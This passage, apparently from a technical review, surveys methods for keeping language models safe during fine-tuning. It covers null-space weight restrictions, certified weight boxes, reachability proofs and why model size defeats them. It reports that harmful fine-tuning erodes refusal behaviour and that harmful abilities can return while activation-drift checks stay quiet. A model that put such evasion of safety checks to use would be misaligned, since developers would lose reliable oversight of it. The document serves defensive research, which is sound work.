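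*NeuronGuard* (2026) reports that the safety and task gradients conflict in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. When they do, its method picks one at random and corrects only that one. This treats the two objectives evenly, but if the method corrects the safety gradient, it leaves the task gradient unchanged and the safety loss can still rise. A barrier condition, by contrast, has to favour safety every time the state is at the edge of the acceptable set.

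### Restrictions chosen before training

Deciding in advance which weight changes are harmless takes less computation. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. Suppose harmful prompts always give the layer inputs proportional to (1, 1). A weight change whose rows are multiples of (1, −1) then leaves the layer's output for those prompts unchanged, because 1 − 1 = 0, but it can still change the output for an ordinary input such as (1, 0). Such changes form the null space of the harmful inputs.

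*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents GuardSpace, a method that runs harmful prompts through the original model, finds the null space of each layer's inputs, and builds the trainable weights so that updates stay within it. If the null space is exact and every other weight is frozen, the model's predictions on those prompts are invariant, whatever the training data, step size or number of updates. The first layer's output on those prompts cannot change, so the second layer's input cannot change, and so on up to the predicted next token.

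The result covers only the prompts used to build the restriction. In the small example, the output for a new harmful prompt with input (1, 0.8) would still change by a fifth as much as the output for input (1, 0). Adding prompts shrinks the null space. In most layers of Llama-2-7B the inputs have 4,096 dimensions, so 4,096 linearly independent token activations, which a few hundred short prompts could supply, leave no exact null space. A method can then restrict updates to the directions in which harmful inputs vary very little, but the protection becomes approximate and weakens as the weights move further.

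Zhang, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on school maths problems. With GuardSpace, the model had an average harmful score of 3.6% and an accuracy of 28.0%. With AsFT, which penalizes movement away from the alignment direction, the average harmful score was 14.4% and the accuracy was 26.0%.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that restricting weights alone is not enough, because a layer with fixed weights still behaves differently if its inputs shift. (Its inputs can shift only if an earlier layer changes, so the argument applies to prompts outside the calibration set, or to methods that leave some matrices free.) Restricting activations alone is not enough either, because weight changes can still alter the model's behavior on prompts nobody checked. *Safety Anchor* (2026) supports this second point with a stress test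 in which a model was trained on harmful examples while its activations were held close to the original ones. The harmful abilities came back with less activation drift than harmless training normally causes.

The CWAC method restricts weight changes to an approximate null space. It also adds a penalty when selected internal features, which a separate network has linked to refusal, drift from their original values on harmful prompts. The table shows the percentage of responses to harmful prompts that a classifier flagged as unsafe, averaged over fine-tuning on three harmless tasks.

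| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Best of five other defences | CWAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.5 | 18.9 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.0 | 17.6 | 9.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.5 | 33.7 | 24.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.2 | 19.7 | 10.1 |

Average task accuracy stayed within a point of ordinary fine-tuning. The average harmful scores are a large improvement, but all twelve CWAC models behind them scored at least 7%, so with a limit of 5% they all ended outside the region. The claim that CWAC "consistently achieves the lowest harmful scores" holds for these averages but not for every task. For example, two other defences had lower harmful scores on Gemma after medical question answering.

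CWAC also degraded under harsher training. When half of the fine-tuning data was harmful, Llama-2-7B's score reached 30.8% with CWAC, compared with 82.0% with ordinary fine-tuning. CWAC's score rose from 35% to 68% as the learning rate increased. An exact restriction would not depend on the learning rate, at least on the prompts it was built from.

WSR-Tune, the method in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, instead rotates each weight matrix so that its axes line up with the main directions of the activations on safety examples. It then freezes the 10% of rotated weights to which a safety loss is most sensitive and trains the rest. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on maths, the average attack success rate was 6.9% with WSR-Tune, compared with 20.8% with ordinary fine-tuning, and accuracy fell from 41.2% to 39.0%.

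Freezing the most sensitive weights in the original coordinates, without the rotation, achieved most of that gain, bringing attack success down to 9.2% with an accuracy of 40.4%. Results for WSR-Tune also varied widely around the average. Direct requests never succeeded, while attacks that used persuasion succeeded 18% of the time.

The numbers from these three papers cannot be compared directly. All three include AsFT as a baseline and use it to fine-tune the same Llama model on the same maths problems, but its accuracy is 26.0% in the first, 57.4% in the second and 19.7% in the third.

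### Why a fixed restriction goes stale

CWAC and WSR-Tune compute their restrictions once, at the starting weights. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) does the same for guard models, which screen the inputs and outputs of other models. But the directions that matter for safety depend on the current weights, so a restriction computed at the start can become wrong as training changes the weights.

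In the two-weight case with a curved set of good models, a fixed restriction can do more harm than no restriction. Unrestricted training happened to follow the curve there, with an alignment loss of 0.013 at time 1. At the origin the sensitive direction is y, so a restriction computed there freezes y. Training then runs straight along the x axis while the curve bends away, and at time 1 the alignment loss is 3.125, about 240 times the loss without the restriction. Computing the restriction ten times, at even intervals, on the way to x = 1 would cut the loss there to about 0.03. The curvature-driven drift that Springer and colleagues describe raises the same difficulty.

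*SafeAnchor* (2026) measured how far the safety subspace (the span of the most safety-relevant weight directions) moved as Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on several domains in turn. The average cosine similarity was at least 0.87 between neighbouring stages and 0.82 from start to finish, where 1 means no movement and unrelated subspaces would score about 0.006. The paper fairly describes this as smooth evolution, but a direction with a cosine of 0.82 to the old one has turned by about 35 degrees, so blocking only the old direction leaves 57% of the new one's length unprotected. The SafeAnchor method was updating its subspace and protecting the model during these runs, so the drift without it could be larger.

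Ponkshe and colleagues questioned whether safety has its own linear subspace at all. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for auditing and repairing fine-tuned models, treats the existence of this subspace as a premise to test before relying on a restriction based on it. Refreshing the subspace does not help if the directions that encode safety also encode the task.

Recomputing the null space every few hundred steps would add little computation to training. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a null space for the opposite purpose, protecting general abilities during safety training, and reports how much computation this takes. For a layer of width d, applying the restriction takes on the order of d³ operations, while processing a text of n tokens takes n²d + nd². When d and n are both 4,096, the restriction takes about half as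 many operations as processing one text. Finding a new null space also takes on the order of d³ operations, plus a pass over the safety prompts.

Measuring h takes too much computation. A refreshed restriction still relies on a modest set of prompts and a proxy for the failure rate, such as the probability of a stock refusal. Estimating the failure rate itself to within 1.5 percentage points requires 10,000 responses from the model. If each batch has 20 training examples, measuring before every step requires 500 test responses per training example. A developer could measure less often, but the margin after each measurement would then have to cover every step until the next one. Certifying a whole region of weights before training starts would avoid these repeated measurements.

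## Can a safe region of weights be certified in advance?

A safe region of weights can be certified in advance for small networks and for the final layers of larger ones. A developer can prove that every weight setting in some region meets a specification, then keep training inside that region without measuring h again. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how to do this.

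### What counts as a safe update

An update mechanism M is any procedure that takes the current weights θ and a new dataset D′ and proposes an update. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call it δ-safe if, for every possible D′,

average of φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x) ≤ δ

where φ scores the updated model on a situation x, and the average runs over the situations of the original task. "Every possible D′" includes data that an attacker chose to do damage. It also includes the empty dataset, which should leave the model as it is, so the starting model has to meet the limit too. The definition says nothing about learning the new task, and a mechanism that never changes any weight satisfies it.

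The locally invariant domain is meant to be a more useful mechanism. It is a connected set of weights that contains the current model and in which every member has an average score of at most δ. "Invariant" here means that the specification holds at every point in the set. Ordinary gradient descent can still move the weights outside it.

Forward invariance comes only from projection. Whenever a training step would leave the domain, the developer replaces the resulting state with the nearest one inside. The projected state is always in the domain, so safety doesn't depend on step size, batch noise or the content of the data. The hard part is proving, before training starts, that every point in the domain is safe.

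### Bounding the outputs of a whole box

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a box, which gives each weight its own permitted range. Projecting the weights onto the box is easy because it only requires clipping each weight to its range.

Interval bound propagation then works out what the models in the box can do. If two numbers have centres m₁ and m₂ and can vary by r₁ and r₂ either way, their product stays within

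|m₁|r₂ + r₁|m₂| + r₁r₂

of m₁m₂. Applying rules like this through the network, layer by layer, gives a range for each output that holds for every weight setting in the box. It takes at most about four times the computation of running the network normally.

The earlier network f(x) = a·b·x is acceptable if its output for x = 1 lies within 0.1 of 1. In a box around (1, 1) that lets each weight vary by r, the output stays within 2r + r² of 1, so the whole box is acceptable for r up to 0.0488. If a training step would move the weights to (1.2, 1), where the output of 1.2 is unacceptable, clipping them to the largest such box gives (1.0488, 1), which is acceptable. But the box covers only a small part of the acceptable strip, so clipping also blocks (2, 0.5), which computes the same function as (1, 1).

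For a classifier, the method compares the lowest score the correct class could get anywhere in the box with the highest score each other class could get. If the correct class's score is higher in every comparison, every model in the box classifies that example correctly. If not, every model may still classify it correctly, because interval arithmetic treats quantities as independent even when they depend on the same weights. This makes the bounds looser than necessary, and increasingly so in deeper networks.

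### From single examples to a failure rate

The specification concerns an average over all situations, and the box contains infinitely many models. One calculation can cover them all. For each situation x, let w(x) be the worst score that any model in the box could get. Any particular model θ′ in the box has φ(θ′, x) ≤ w(x) for every x, so

average of φ(θ′, x) ≤ average of w(x)

Because the right-hand side doesn't depend on θ′, a bound on the average of w bounds the failure rate of every model in the box at once.

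The bound is pessimistic because each situation may have a different worst model. Suppose there are ten situations, one model in the box fails only the first, another fails only the second, and the rest fail none. No model fails in more than 10% of the situations, but the average of w is 20%.

In practice, the average of w has to be estimated from a sample. Since w(x) is a single number per example, Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. With 10,000 independent examples, the correction is 1.5 percentage points, the same as for testing one model, but the resulting bound covers every later update that stays in the box.

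This works only if the developer fixes the box before drawing the sample. The search enlarges the box as far as its examples allow, so w looks better on those examples than on new ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that a box fitted to a single test example could be very large and its guarantee almost worthless.

Their own treatment has a gap. They state the correction for one updated model, which is weaker than a statement about all possible updates. They also call for held-out data, but their main algorithm passes the task's training data to the box search. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) give the right condition in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, which addresses a related problem. The validation sample must be independent of the training data, and the regions must be fixed before anyone looks at the sample. If there are several regions, they divide the permitted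 chance of error among them. With ten boxes and 10,000 examples, that raises the correction from 1.5 to about 1.9 percentage points. The gap is therefore easy to close by drawing a fresh sample after the search has finished.

### Finding a box worth having

A region that holds only the current weights is a locally invariant domain, but a model confined to it cannot learn anything. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore look for the largest box they can certify. They reason that if one region contains another, the larger region's best model for a new task is at least as good as the smaller region's best.

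They search for it by maximizing

size of box + λ(δ − average of w)

The algorithm alternates between adjusting the box and adjusting the penalty weight λ, which rises when the box exceeds the limit and falls when there is slack. Accuracy has no useful gradient, so the search instead uses the probability the model assigns to the correct class. This substitution can leave the final box slightly over the limit, so a last step recomputes the bound with actual accuracy, and only that result counts as the certificate.

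But the largest box is often not the most useful one. In the disc example, the largest box centred on the origin is a square that lets each weight reach 0.707. If the loss on the new data is lowest at (2, 0), the model stops at (0.707, 0) with a loss of 0.84. A thinner box that lets the first weight reach 0.95 and the second 0.31 has 41% less area, but it lets the model reach (0.95, 0), where the loss is 0.55. If the loss were lowest at (0, 2) instead, the thin box would be much worse than the square, with a loss of 1.42.

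Similarly, in a real search, the box was still growing after 1,000 iterations, but the boxes that allowed the best performance on the next task had appeared early. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that the search keeps widening the ranges of weights that hardly matter while narrowly restricting those needed for the next task. They save boxes during the search, certify each one, and project onto whichever saved box gives the best result.

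Another version, called "look-ahead", uses a small amount of data from the next task to estimate which weights matter for that task. It freezes the other weights and gives all the room for change to the rest. The test used the hardest form of Split-MNIST, in which a network learns handwritten digits two at a time and must tell apart all the digits seen so far. The table gives average accuracy on the second pair of digits for two ways of estimating importance.

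| Share of weights frozen | Synaptic intelligence | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 70% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 82.5% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 85% | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| 95% | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Without such biasing, accuracy was 0.20, so the certified box had almost stopped the network from learning. Biasing without look-ahead data raised accuracy to at most 0.39. The 0.73 is probably a little optimistic because it is the best of seven settings. Even at that setting, results varied a lot between the 15 random seeds (standard deviation 0.15 to 0.18).

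With look-ahead, the guarantee still holds for any data. Look-ahead changes which tasks the model has room to learn, so it helps only if the developer can guess which tasks will come later.

### What has been certified so far

The main Split-MNIST experiments used a network with two convolutional layers of eight channels each and one dense layer. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ran each setting 100 times with random pairings of digits. When the network was given the identity of the digit pair, every method learned new digits and retained the old ones. In the harder settings, accuracy fell as tasks accumulated. The certified method was competitive with the usual ones, such as elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Unlike EWC, it also guaranteed a minimum accuracy on old tasks. Training on two tasks with the certified method took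 43 seconds, including 13 to find the box, compared with 16 for ordinary training.

For Split-CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, they trained all of ResNet18, a larger network, on the first task. They then updated only its final layer, so the certificate covers changes to that layer alone. When the network had to separate animals from vehicles, it was consistently more accurate than the baselines, but its certified minimum accuracy was lower than the accuracy the uncertified baselines achieved.

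The experiments with language models also kept the deeper layers fixed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues took frozen embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarize a text, from models by OpenAI, Voyage AI and others. They trained a single linear layer on these to recognize hate speech in one dataset, certified a box for the layer's weights, and then updated the layer on five other hate-speech datasets. In a second experiment, they updated an English sentiment classifier on texts in other languages.

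In both cases they certified nontrivial lower bounds on performance on the original task, and performance on the new data was often close to the baseline. The comparison with the baseline is somewhat unreliable, because the baseline used only one of the embedding models for each task (M2-BERT for hate speech and Voyage-3 for sentiment). When a certified classifier built on a different model did better, the embeddings may explain the difference.

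A single linear layer is also the easiest case for this method. Each weight affects the score of only one class, so all the worst-case scores can occur together in one model, and the interval bound for each example is exact. The bound on the average over examples is loose only because different examples have different worst-case models.

In reinforcement learning, the certificate can cover what an agent does, which brings the method a step closer to dispositions. In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) trained agents in small grid worlds, including Frozen Lake, where the agent has to cross the ice without falling into a hole. They listed every square where some move could lead into a hole and certified a box of weights in which the agent's preferred move is safe on all of those squares. Because the list is complete, the certificate needs no sampling and holds with certainty.

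The most likely move is hard to optimize directly, so the method bounds the total probability of the safe moves. Suppose a square has m safe moves and their total probability exceeds m/(m + 1). Then at least one safe move has a probability above 1/(m + 1), and the unsafe moves together have less than that, so the most likely move is safe. The threshold is 1/2 with one safe move and 3/4 with three.

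They then moved the holes and trained the agents on the new layout, clipping the weights after every step. The table shows averages over ten runs on the standard four-by-four board.

| Method | Risky squares handled safely, old layout | Safe journeys, old layout | Success, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained training | 0.88 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| EWC | 0.94 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

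The unconstrained agents still chose safely on 88% of the risky squares, but only one journey in ten was safe. A single unsafe choice makes the whole journey unsafe, so agents that choose safely in most situations can still complete few journeys safely.

On an eight-by-eight board, SafeAdapt's success on the new layout dropped to 0.88, while the other methods stayed at 1.00. Anisimov and colleagues note that their theorem does not guarantee the box contains a good policy for the new task. The theorem also assumes that the agent always takes its most likely move, and it covers only the holes in the old layout. The policy networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of 64 units for Frozen Lake.

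### Running out of room

A model that learns several tasks in turn has to stay acceptable on all the earlier ones. Each task gets its own box, and training must stay in the intersection of the boxes. The intersection is also a box, so it is easy to compute. It always contains the current model, because training kept the model inside the old box and the new box is built around the model. But the intersection can only shrink as tasks are added. If each task cuts the remaining range of some weight by 10%, that weight has 12% of its original range left after 20 tasks. Training can also get stuck earlier if no model in the remaining box meets the limit on the newest task.

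A developer who keeps some data from earlier tasks can compute a new box around the current model, and this box may extend beyond the old one. In the hardest Split-MNIST setting, the certified method with 15,000 stored examples beat A-GEM, an established method that also stores old data.

The idea of certified boxes is older. InterContiNet, from Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, puts the box for each task inside the box for the previous one. It doesn't need clipping, because it writes each weight as

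new value = old centre + tanh(μ) × old half-width

and trains μ instead of the weight. As tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the weight can't leave the old box. After each task, the algorithm starts with the widest box that fits inside the old one and shrinks it until the certified accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the actual accuracy.

That fraction sets the trade-off between the guarantee and room to learn. In one experiment with pictures of clothing, the network had 95.3% accuracy after the first task. A fraction of 95% guarantees that accuracy on that task never falls below about 90.5%, but the box shrinks quickly and later tasks suffer. A fraction of 5% leaves much more room but guarantees only 4.8% accuracy on the first task, although actual accuracy stayed above 90%.

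On harder images the guarantee was uninformative. For CIFAR-10, Wołczyk and colleagues set the fraction to 10%, so the guaranteed accuracy on two-class tasks was below 10%, while random guessing gives 50%. They also computed their guarantees on the training data, with no correction for finite samples.

The method also greatly impaired learning. On the hardest form of Split-MNIST, InterContiNet reached 40.7% accuracy, well above EWC's 18.9% but far below the 98.5% of a network trained on all ten digits at once.

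Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues criticize InterContiNet for using any valid box instead of searching for a large one. They also found it prone to collapse, with boxes so tight that learning almost stopped. In the original experiments, the learning rate for the width of the box ranged from 1,000 down to 10⁻²⁰. They attribute this range to interval bounds so loose that the search could take only tiny steps.

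A successor, *HINT* (Krukowski, Bielawska and colleagues, 2024), generates the boxes with a second network that turns small intervals into ranges for all the weights of the first. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues don't regard HINT's guarantee as strictly sound, because it puts no hard constraint on how the second network's own weights change. A forward invariance proof would have to cover those weights too, because they are part of the state.

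### What a generative model would need

Nobody in these studies certified the values of a model that writes text. In their language-model experiments, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues froze the language models and certified how accurately a small classifier sorted their embeddings. They overstate these results by presenting them as the first empirical evidence that guarantees of preserved alignment are possible in real systems.

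A certificate for generated text would have to bound the probability of a bad response for every model in the box. Interval bounds could, in principle, give the lowest probability that any model in the box assigns to one particular text. If someone lists acceptable responses to a prompt, then

failure rate ≤ 1 − sum of the lowest probabilities of the listed responses

To certify a 5% limit, the listed responses must together have at least 95% of the probability everywhere in the box. A stock refusal could conceivably meet this requirement, but if each of its 20 tokens is guaranteed a probability of only 0.99 throughout the box, the whole refusal is guaranteed only about 0.82. For open conversation, the list would be impractically long because nearly every response is new.

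Randomized smoothing doesn't require analyzing the network's internals, so it could apply to generated text. Chen and colleagues propose it as a way to certify models against damage from fine-tuning. The operator adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight, drawing new noise for each input. If the underlying weights move a distance r, the average failure rate of these noisy copies changes by at most about 0.4r/σ. So if the noisy copies fail 1% of the time and the limit is 5%, the weights can move 0.1σ in any direction without exceeding the limit. A sharper version of the bound allows 0.68σ.

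The certified region is then a ball, and projecting the weights onto the ball would again make it forward invariant. But the guarantee covers the average over noisy copies of the model, so people would have to use the noisy copies too. And σ can't be larger than the noise the model tolerates, so the width of the safety basin limits the size of the ball.

Another approach leaves training unchanged and bounds the weights it could produce. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker use abstract gradient training, which carries intervals through the training process. This gives a box containing every model that training could have produced if up to k training examples had been different. If k is the size of the dataset, the box contains every model that could result from any dataset of that size, with the batch order and other random choices fixed. If such a box lay inside the acceptable region, the trained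 model would be acceptable without any projection.

They use these boxes instead to bound how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. Their largest language-model experiments again trained only a classifier on top of a frozen model. The boxes also become very loose with deeper networks or longer training.

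## Why is high dimension an obstacle?

Each weight is one dimension of the state, and even a small chat model has about 8 billion weights. Computing an invariant set in that many dimensions takes a very large amount of computation. Bounds that are easier to compute could replace the exact calculation, but they become too loose to use. Testing is also unlikely to find the directions in which the model is about to fail.

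### Computing an invariant set

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a standard way to compute an invariant set. It assigns each starting state the lowest value that h reaches on the trajectory from that state. The states assigned zero or more form an invariant set. The traditional method calculates these values on a grid, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) calls this growth the main challenge.

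A grid with ten points per axis has a million points in six dimensions. With 100 points per axis and 8 bytes per value, a grid needs about 80 gigabytes in five dimensions and 8 terabytes in six. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) puts the practical limit at about five dimensions. If each of a model's 8 billion weights is a dimension, the number of grid points at ten per axis is a 1 followed by 8 billion zeros.

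*Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the grid with a small neural network that estimates the value of any state. Because the estimates contain errors, the set they define may not be invariant. The method therefore searches the set for states that are unsafe or that leave it in one step, and retrains the network on these counterexamples. When the search finds almost none, an exact solver either finds another counterexample or proves that none exists.

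They tested the method on Cersyve-9, their benchmark of nine control tasks with two to six state variables. It succeeded on all nine, including these six:

| Task | State variables | Failed proofs first | Final proof (seconds) | Share of safe states recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 94% |
| Unicycle | 3 | 0 | 11.6 | 91% |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 0 | 171.5 | 40% |
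| Point mass | 4 | 3 | 48.2 | 59% |
| Robot dog | 5 | 1 | 311.9 | 87% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 14 | 5.5 | 40% |

The number of dimensions is not the only thing that matters. The robot arm has linear dynamics, which made the final proof quick. Training the networks to have fewer linear pieces also helped a lot. On a four-variable quadrotor task, it cut the final proof to 2.9 seconds, when without it the method had run out of time after two hours. (Where the dynamics were nonlinear, the proofs cover a network fitted to them and not the original equations.)

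The value network for the robot arm has about 1,300 weights, so determining whether further training would keep it acceptable is already a 1,300-dimensional problem, far larger than a six-dimensional one.

Other exact methods do somewhat better on easier systems. *SCORE* (2026) gave four of them ten minutes each on linear systems of increasing size. Two stopped at 2 dimensions, one at 10, and the best at 20.

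*Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2026) certifies invariant sets in up to 56 dimensions. The sets are polytopes, which have flat faces. The method bounds the velocity over each whole face at once, and if the velocity points inward on every face, Nagumo's theorem makes the polytope invariant. This scales well because a box in 56 dimensions has only 112 faces, although it has 2⁵⁶ corners. Training a certified controller for a line of 28 vehicles took about 25 minutes. The task's structure helped, since all the vehicles shared one small controller and each responded only to a few others.

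Proofs can handle many more dimensions when the system has more structure. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables in 13 minutes. The systems it covers are monotone, meaning that raising one variable never lowers any variable later. The unsafe states must also be those where variables are too high, as when traffic becomes too dense. A simulation from the top corner of a box of states then bounds those from every other point in the box, so a few well-chosen simulations can replace a grid. Two general methods, run for comparison on a model of animal populations, failed in three or more dimensions.

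Gradient descent isn't monotone in general, because that would require every mixed second derivative of the loss to be zero or negative. For the two-weight network f(x) = a·b·x with the loss ½(ab − 1)², the mixed derivative is 2ab − 1, which is positive whenever ab > ½. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but such an embedding typically tracks an upper and a lower bound for each variable, which brings back the looseness of interval arithmetic.

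| Proof method | Largest system | State variables |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | General | About 5 |
| Neural value function with exact solver | Robot arm | 6 |
| Best exact method in the ten-minute test | Linear | 20 |
| Certified polytope | Line of vehicles | 56 |
| Monotone barrier function | Oscillator network | 13,659 |
| None so far | Small chat model | 8,000,000,000 |

The last row is about 140 million times the size of the vehicle problem and almost 600,000 times the size of the oscillator network.

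Avoiding exponential growth in computation would not be enough to close this gap. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) builds the proof into the training of the barrier function, and the computation required grows only polynomially with dimension. But for 8 billion weights, even a table with one entry per pair of weights would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. That leaves methods whose computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights, such as interval bounds.

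### How interval bounds grow

In a layer with 1,000 inputs of size 1, each output is a sum of 1,000 products. If each weight can vary by 0.001 either way, so can each product, and the output can vary by up to 1 either way.

Suppose the next layer has typical weights near 0.03. It adds up 1,000 uncertain inputs, each multiplied by about 0.03, which turns an uncertainty of 1 into 30. The second layer's own weights are uncertain too, and that brings the total to 32. If the activations stay near size 1, the rule for each further layer is

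r(next) = 1 + 31r

where r is the uncertainty of each output. The third layer gives 993 and the tenth about 27 trillion.

Most of this growth is an artefact of the method. Any single output of the second layer could change by 30, because the 1,000 inputs could shift up or down in the pattern that matches the signs of that output's weights. Other outputs need different patterns, but interval arithmetic keeps only a range for each output, so it allows all of them to reach their extremes together. In a linear network with random weights, two consecutive layers act like one layer whose weights are again near 0.03. The shift in the first layer's outputs can therefore change a third-layer output by only about 30, while the interval bound allows 900.

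To keep the tenth layer's outputs within 0.1, each weight could vary by only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸. In bfloat16, a common storage format for language models, neighbouring numbers near 0.03 are about 0.0001 apart, so the certified box would contain only the current model.

Experiments show the same pattern. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) studied intervals on a network's inputs, which grow in the same way as they pass through the layers. The bounds loosened polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. Training the networks for tight bounds reversed the trend with depth beyond seven layers, but reduced accuracy.

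Uncertainty in an early layer passes through more layers than uncertainty in a late one, so it grows more. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore expect their certified boxes to be narrower for early layers, and warn that those layers may be effectively frozen in a deep enough network.

### Why random tests miss the dangerous directions

A developer who can't find a proof might test many points on the boundary instead. In the disc example with the target c at distance 2, Nagumo's condition failed within 60 degrees of the direction of c. Testing ten random boundary points would have revealed the failure about 98% of the time.

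In higher dimensions the disc becomes a ball, and the condition still fails at points on the surface within 60 degrees of c. These points form a cap that covers a quarter of the surface in three dimensions, about one part in 20 million in 100 dimensions, and about one part in 10^500,000,000 with 8 billion weights. No feasible number of random checks would hit the cap, but a model that starts at the centre moves straight towards the middle of it.

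This is why the safety basins that Peng and colleagues found along random directions say so little about where training will lead.

Following gradients is a much better way to search, but it can also miss failures. On the six-dimensional robot arm task, Yang and colleagues searched from 1,000 states at a time until they could find hardly any counterexamples. The exact solver then found one that the search had missed, and this happened 14 times before the proof succeeded. For a language model, there is no exact solver to catch what the search misses.

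*SCORE* tries to estimate what a search has missed. The method starts from many random states, climbs towards the points where the safety condition comes closest to failing, and fits a statistical distribution to the worst values. It accepted a 500-dimensional system within the ten-minute limit. But the guarantee holds only if the search explored all the relevant regions, which a finite run cannot establish. The system was also linear, and for a stable linear system of that size, solving one matrix equation gives an exact proof.

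### Do updates use only a few directions?

An invariance proof only has to consider the directions in which training can move the model, so the state has fewer dimensions if developers freeze the other directions.

LoRA reduces the number of dimensions to some extent. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a typical LoRA correction has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Correcting four such matrices in each of 32 layers gives about 8.4 million dimensions, still 150,000 times as many as in the vehicle problem. The LoRA runs by Guo and colleagues on harmless data also showed that limiting training to fewer directions doesn't make those directions safe.

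A developer could go further and allow only three directions. A grid with ten points per axis would then contain 1,000 models. At 10,000 test responses per model, that is 10 million responses, which is expensive but possible. Six directions would take 10 billion. The developer would also need a bound on how sharply h can change between grid points.

The directions also have to suit the task. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that freezing most of a small network's weights worked well only when they used data from the next task to choose which weights to freeze. They saw similar benefits from such data when they trained classifiers on top of frozen language models. This supports the idea that one known task needs only part of the weight space, but it is little evidence about a long series of unknown tasks. If each round of training uses ten new directions, 100 rounds can span 1,000 dimensions,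 and a proof that covers each round separately doesn't cover combinations of directions from different rounds.

### Does acceptability depend on only a few directions?

High dimension would also not be an obstacle if h depended on only a few fixed combinations of weights, even if training moved through billions of dimensions. With five such combinations, the boundary would be a shape in five dimensions, and a grid could cover it however large the model was.

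Control engineers have long used this kind of structure. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi-based Guaranteed Safety Analysis via System Decomposition* (2016) splits certain systems into smaller parts, computes a set for each part, and combines these into the exact set for the whole system. This made the computation tractable for a six-dimensional quadrotor. But engineers can tell where to split the quadrotor from its equations, and nobody has such equations for a language model's values.

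The evidence from language models is mixed. Springer and colleagues found a few dominant directions in the Fisher information, but only at the starting weights. Ponkshe and colleagues found no linear subspace that affected only safety.

Even strong evidence that only a few directions are sensitive at one point would not show that the region depends on only a few dimensions, because the sensitive directions can change from point to point. In the extreme case of the ball, h has a nonzero slope in only one direction at each boundary point, straight out from the centre. That direction is different at every boundary point, so the region depends on all the dimensions. If a developer measured the slope at one point and protected only that direction, the model could still leave the ball in any of the others.

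In the *SafeAnchor* experiments, the safety subspace rotated by roughly 35 degrees over several rounds of fine-tuning. That could still be compatible with a low-dimensional region if the subspace stayed within a slightly larger fixed one. Researchers could test this by measuring the sensitive directions at many points along many training runs and counting the dimensions they span together. If the count levelled off at a few dozen, a low-dimensional proof would look much more plausible, although it would still have to rule out sensitive directions elsewhere. If the count kept rising with each new task, the low-dimensional approach would fail.

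### Would a small set be enough?

The most practical reply is that certifying a small set around the current model is enough if training stays inside that set, as with locally invariant domains.

Accepting a smaller certified set can save a lot of time. On a segway with three state variables, Harapanahalli and Coogan certified a polytope in two and a half minutes, whereas an earlier method, FI-ODE (Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022), took at least 46. FI-ODE covers the boundary with a grid of test points and proves that the condition holds around each one. The polytope had about a hundredth of the volume of the FI-ODE set, but in three dimensions that makes it only about five times narrower on average.

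Volume is an even worse guide in high dimensions. Shrinking a set to a fifth of its width in each of 56 dimensions leaves less than 10⁻³⁹ of its volume, but the set may still be wide enough to be useful. Its usefulness depends on how far the model can move within it in the directions that the new task requires.

Boxes do badly by this measure when only a few directions are useful. If the acceptable region were a ball of radius 1 in 8 billion dimensions, the largest cube centred in it would let each weight move by only 0.000011. An update spread evenly over all the weights could still have length 1, but one confined to 1,000 weights could be at most 0.00035 long. A box stretched along those 1,000 weights would allow a much longer update, but the developer would have to know in advance which weights they were.

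The other way to make a small set useful is to avoid depth. If a developer trains only a language model's output layer, the activations entering that layer are fixed for any given text, so uncertainty doesn't build up from layer to layer. With 4,096 inputs of size 1, each weight could vary by about 0.00002, trillions of times more than in the ten-layer example, while the scores that determine the next token stayed within 0.1. But this helps only if training the output layer can teach the model what it needs to learn, and the developer would still have to turn bounds on single tokens into a bound on the failure rate of whole responses.

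## Can the guarantee survive noise and an unlimited number of updates?

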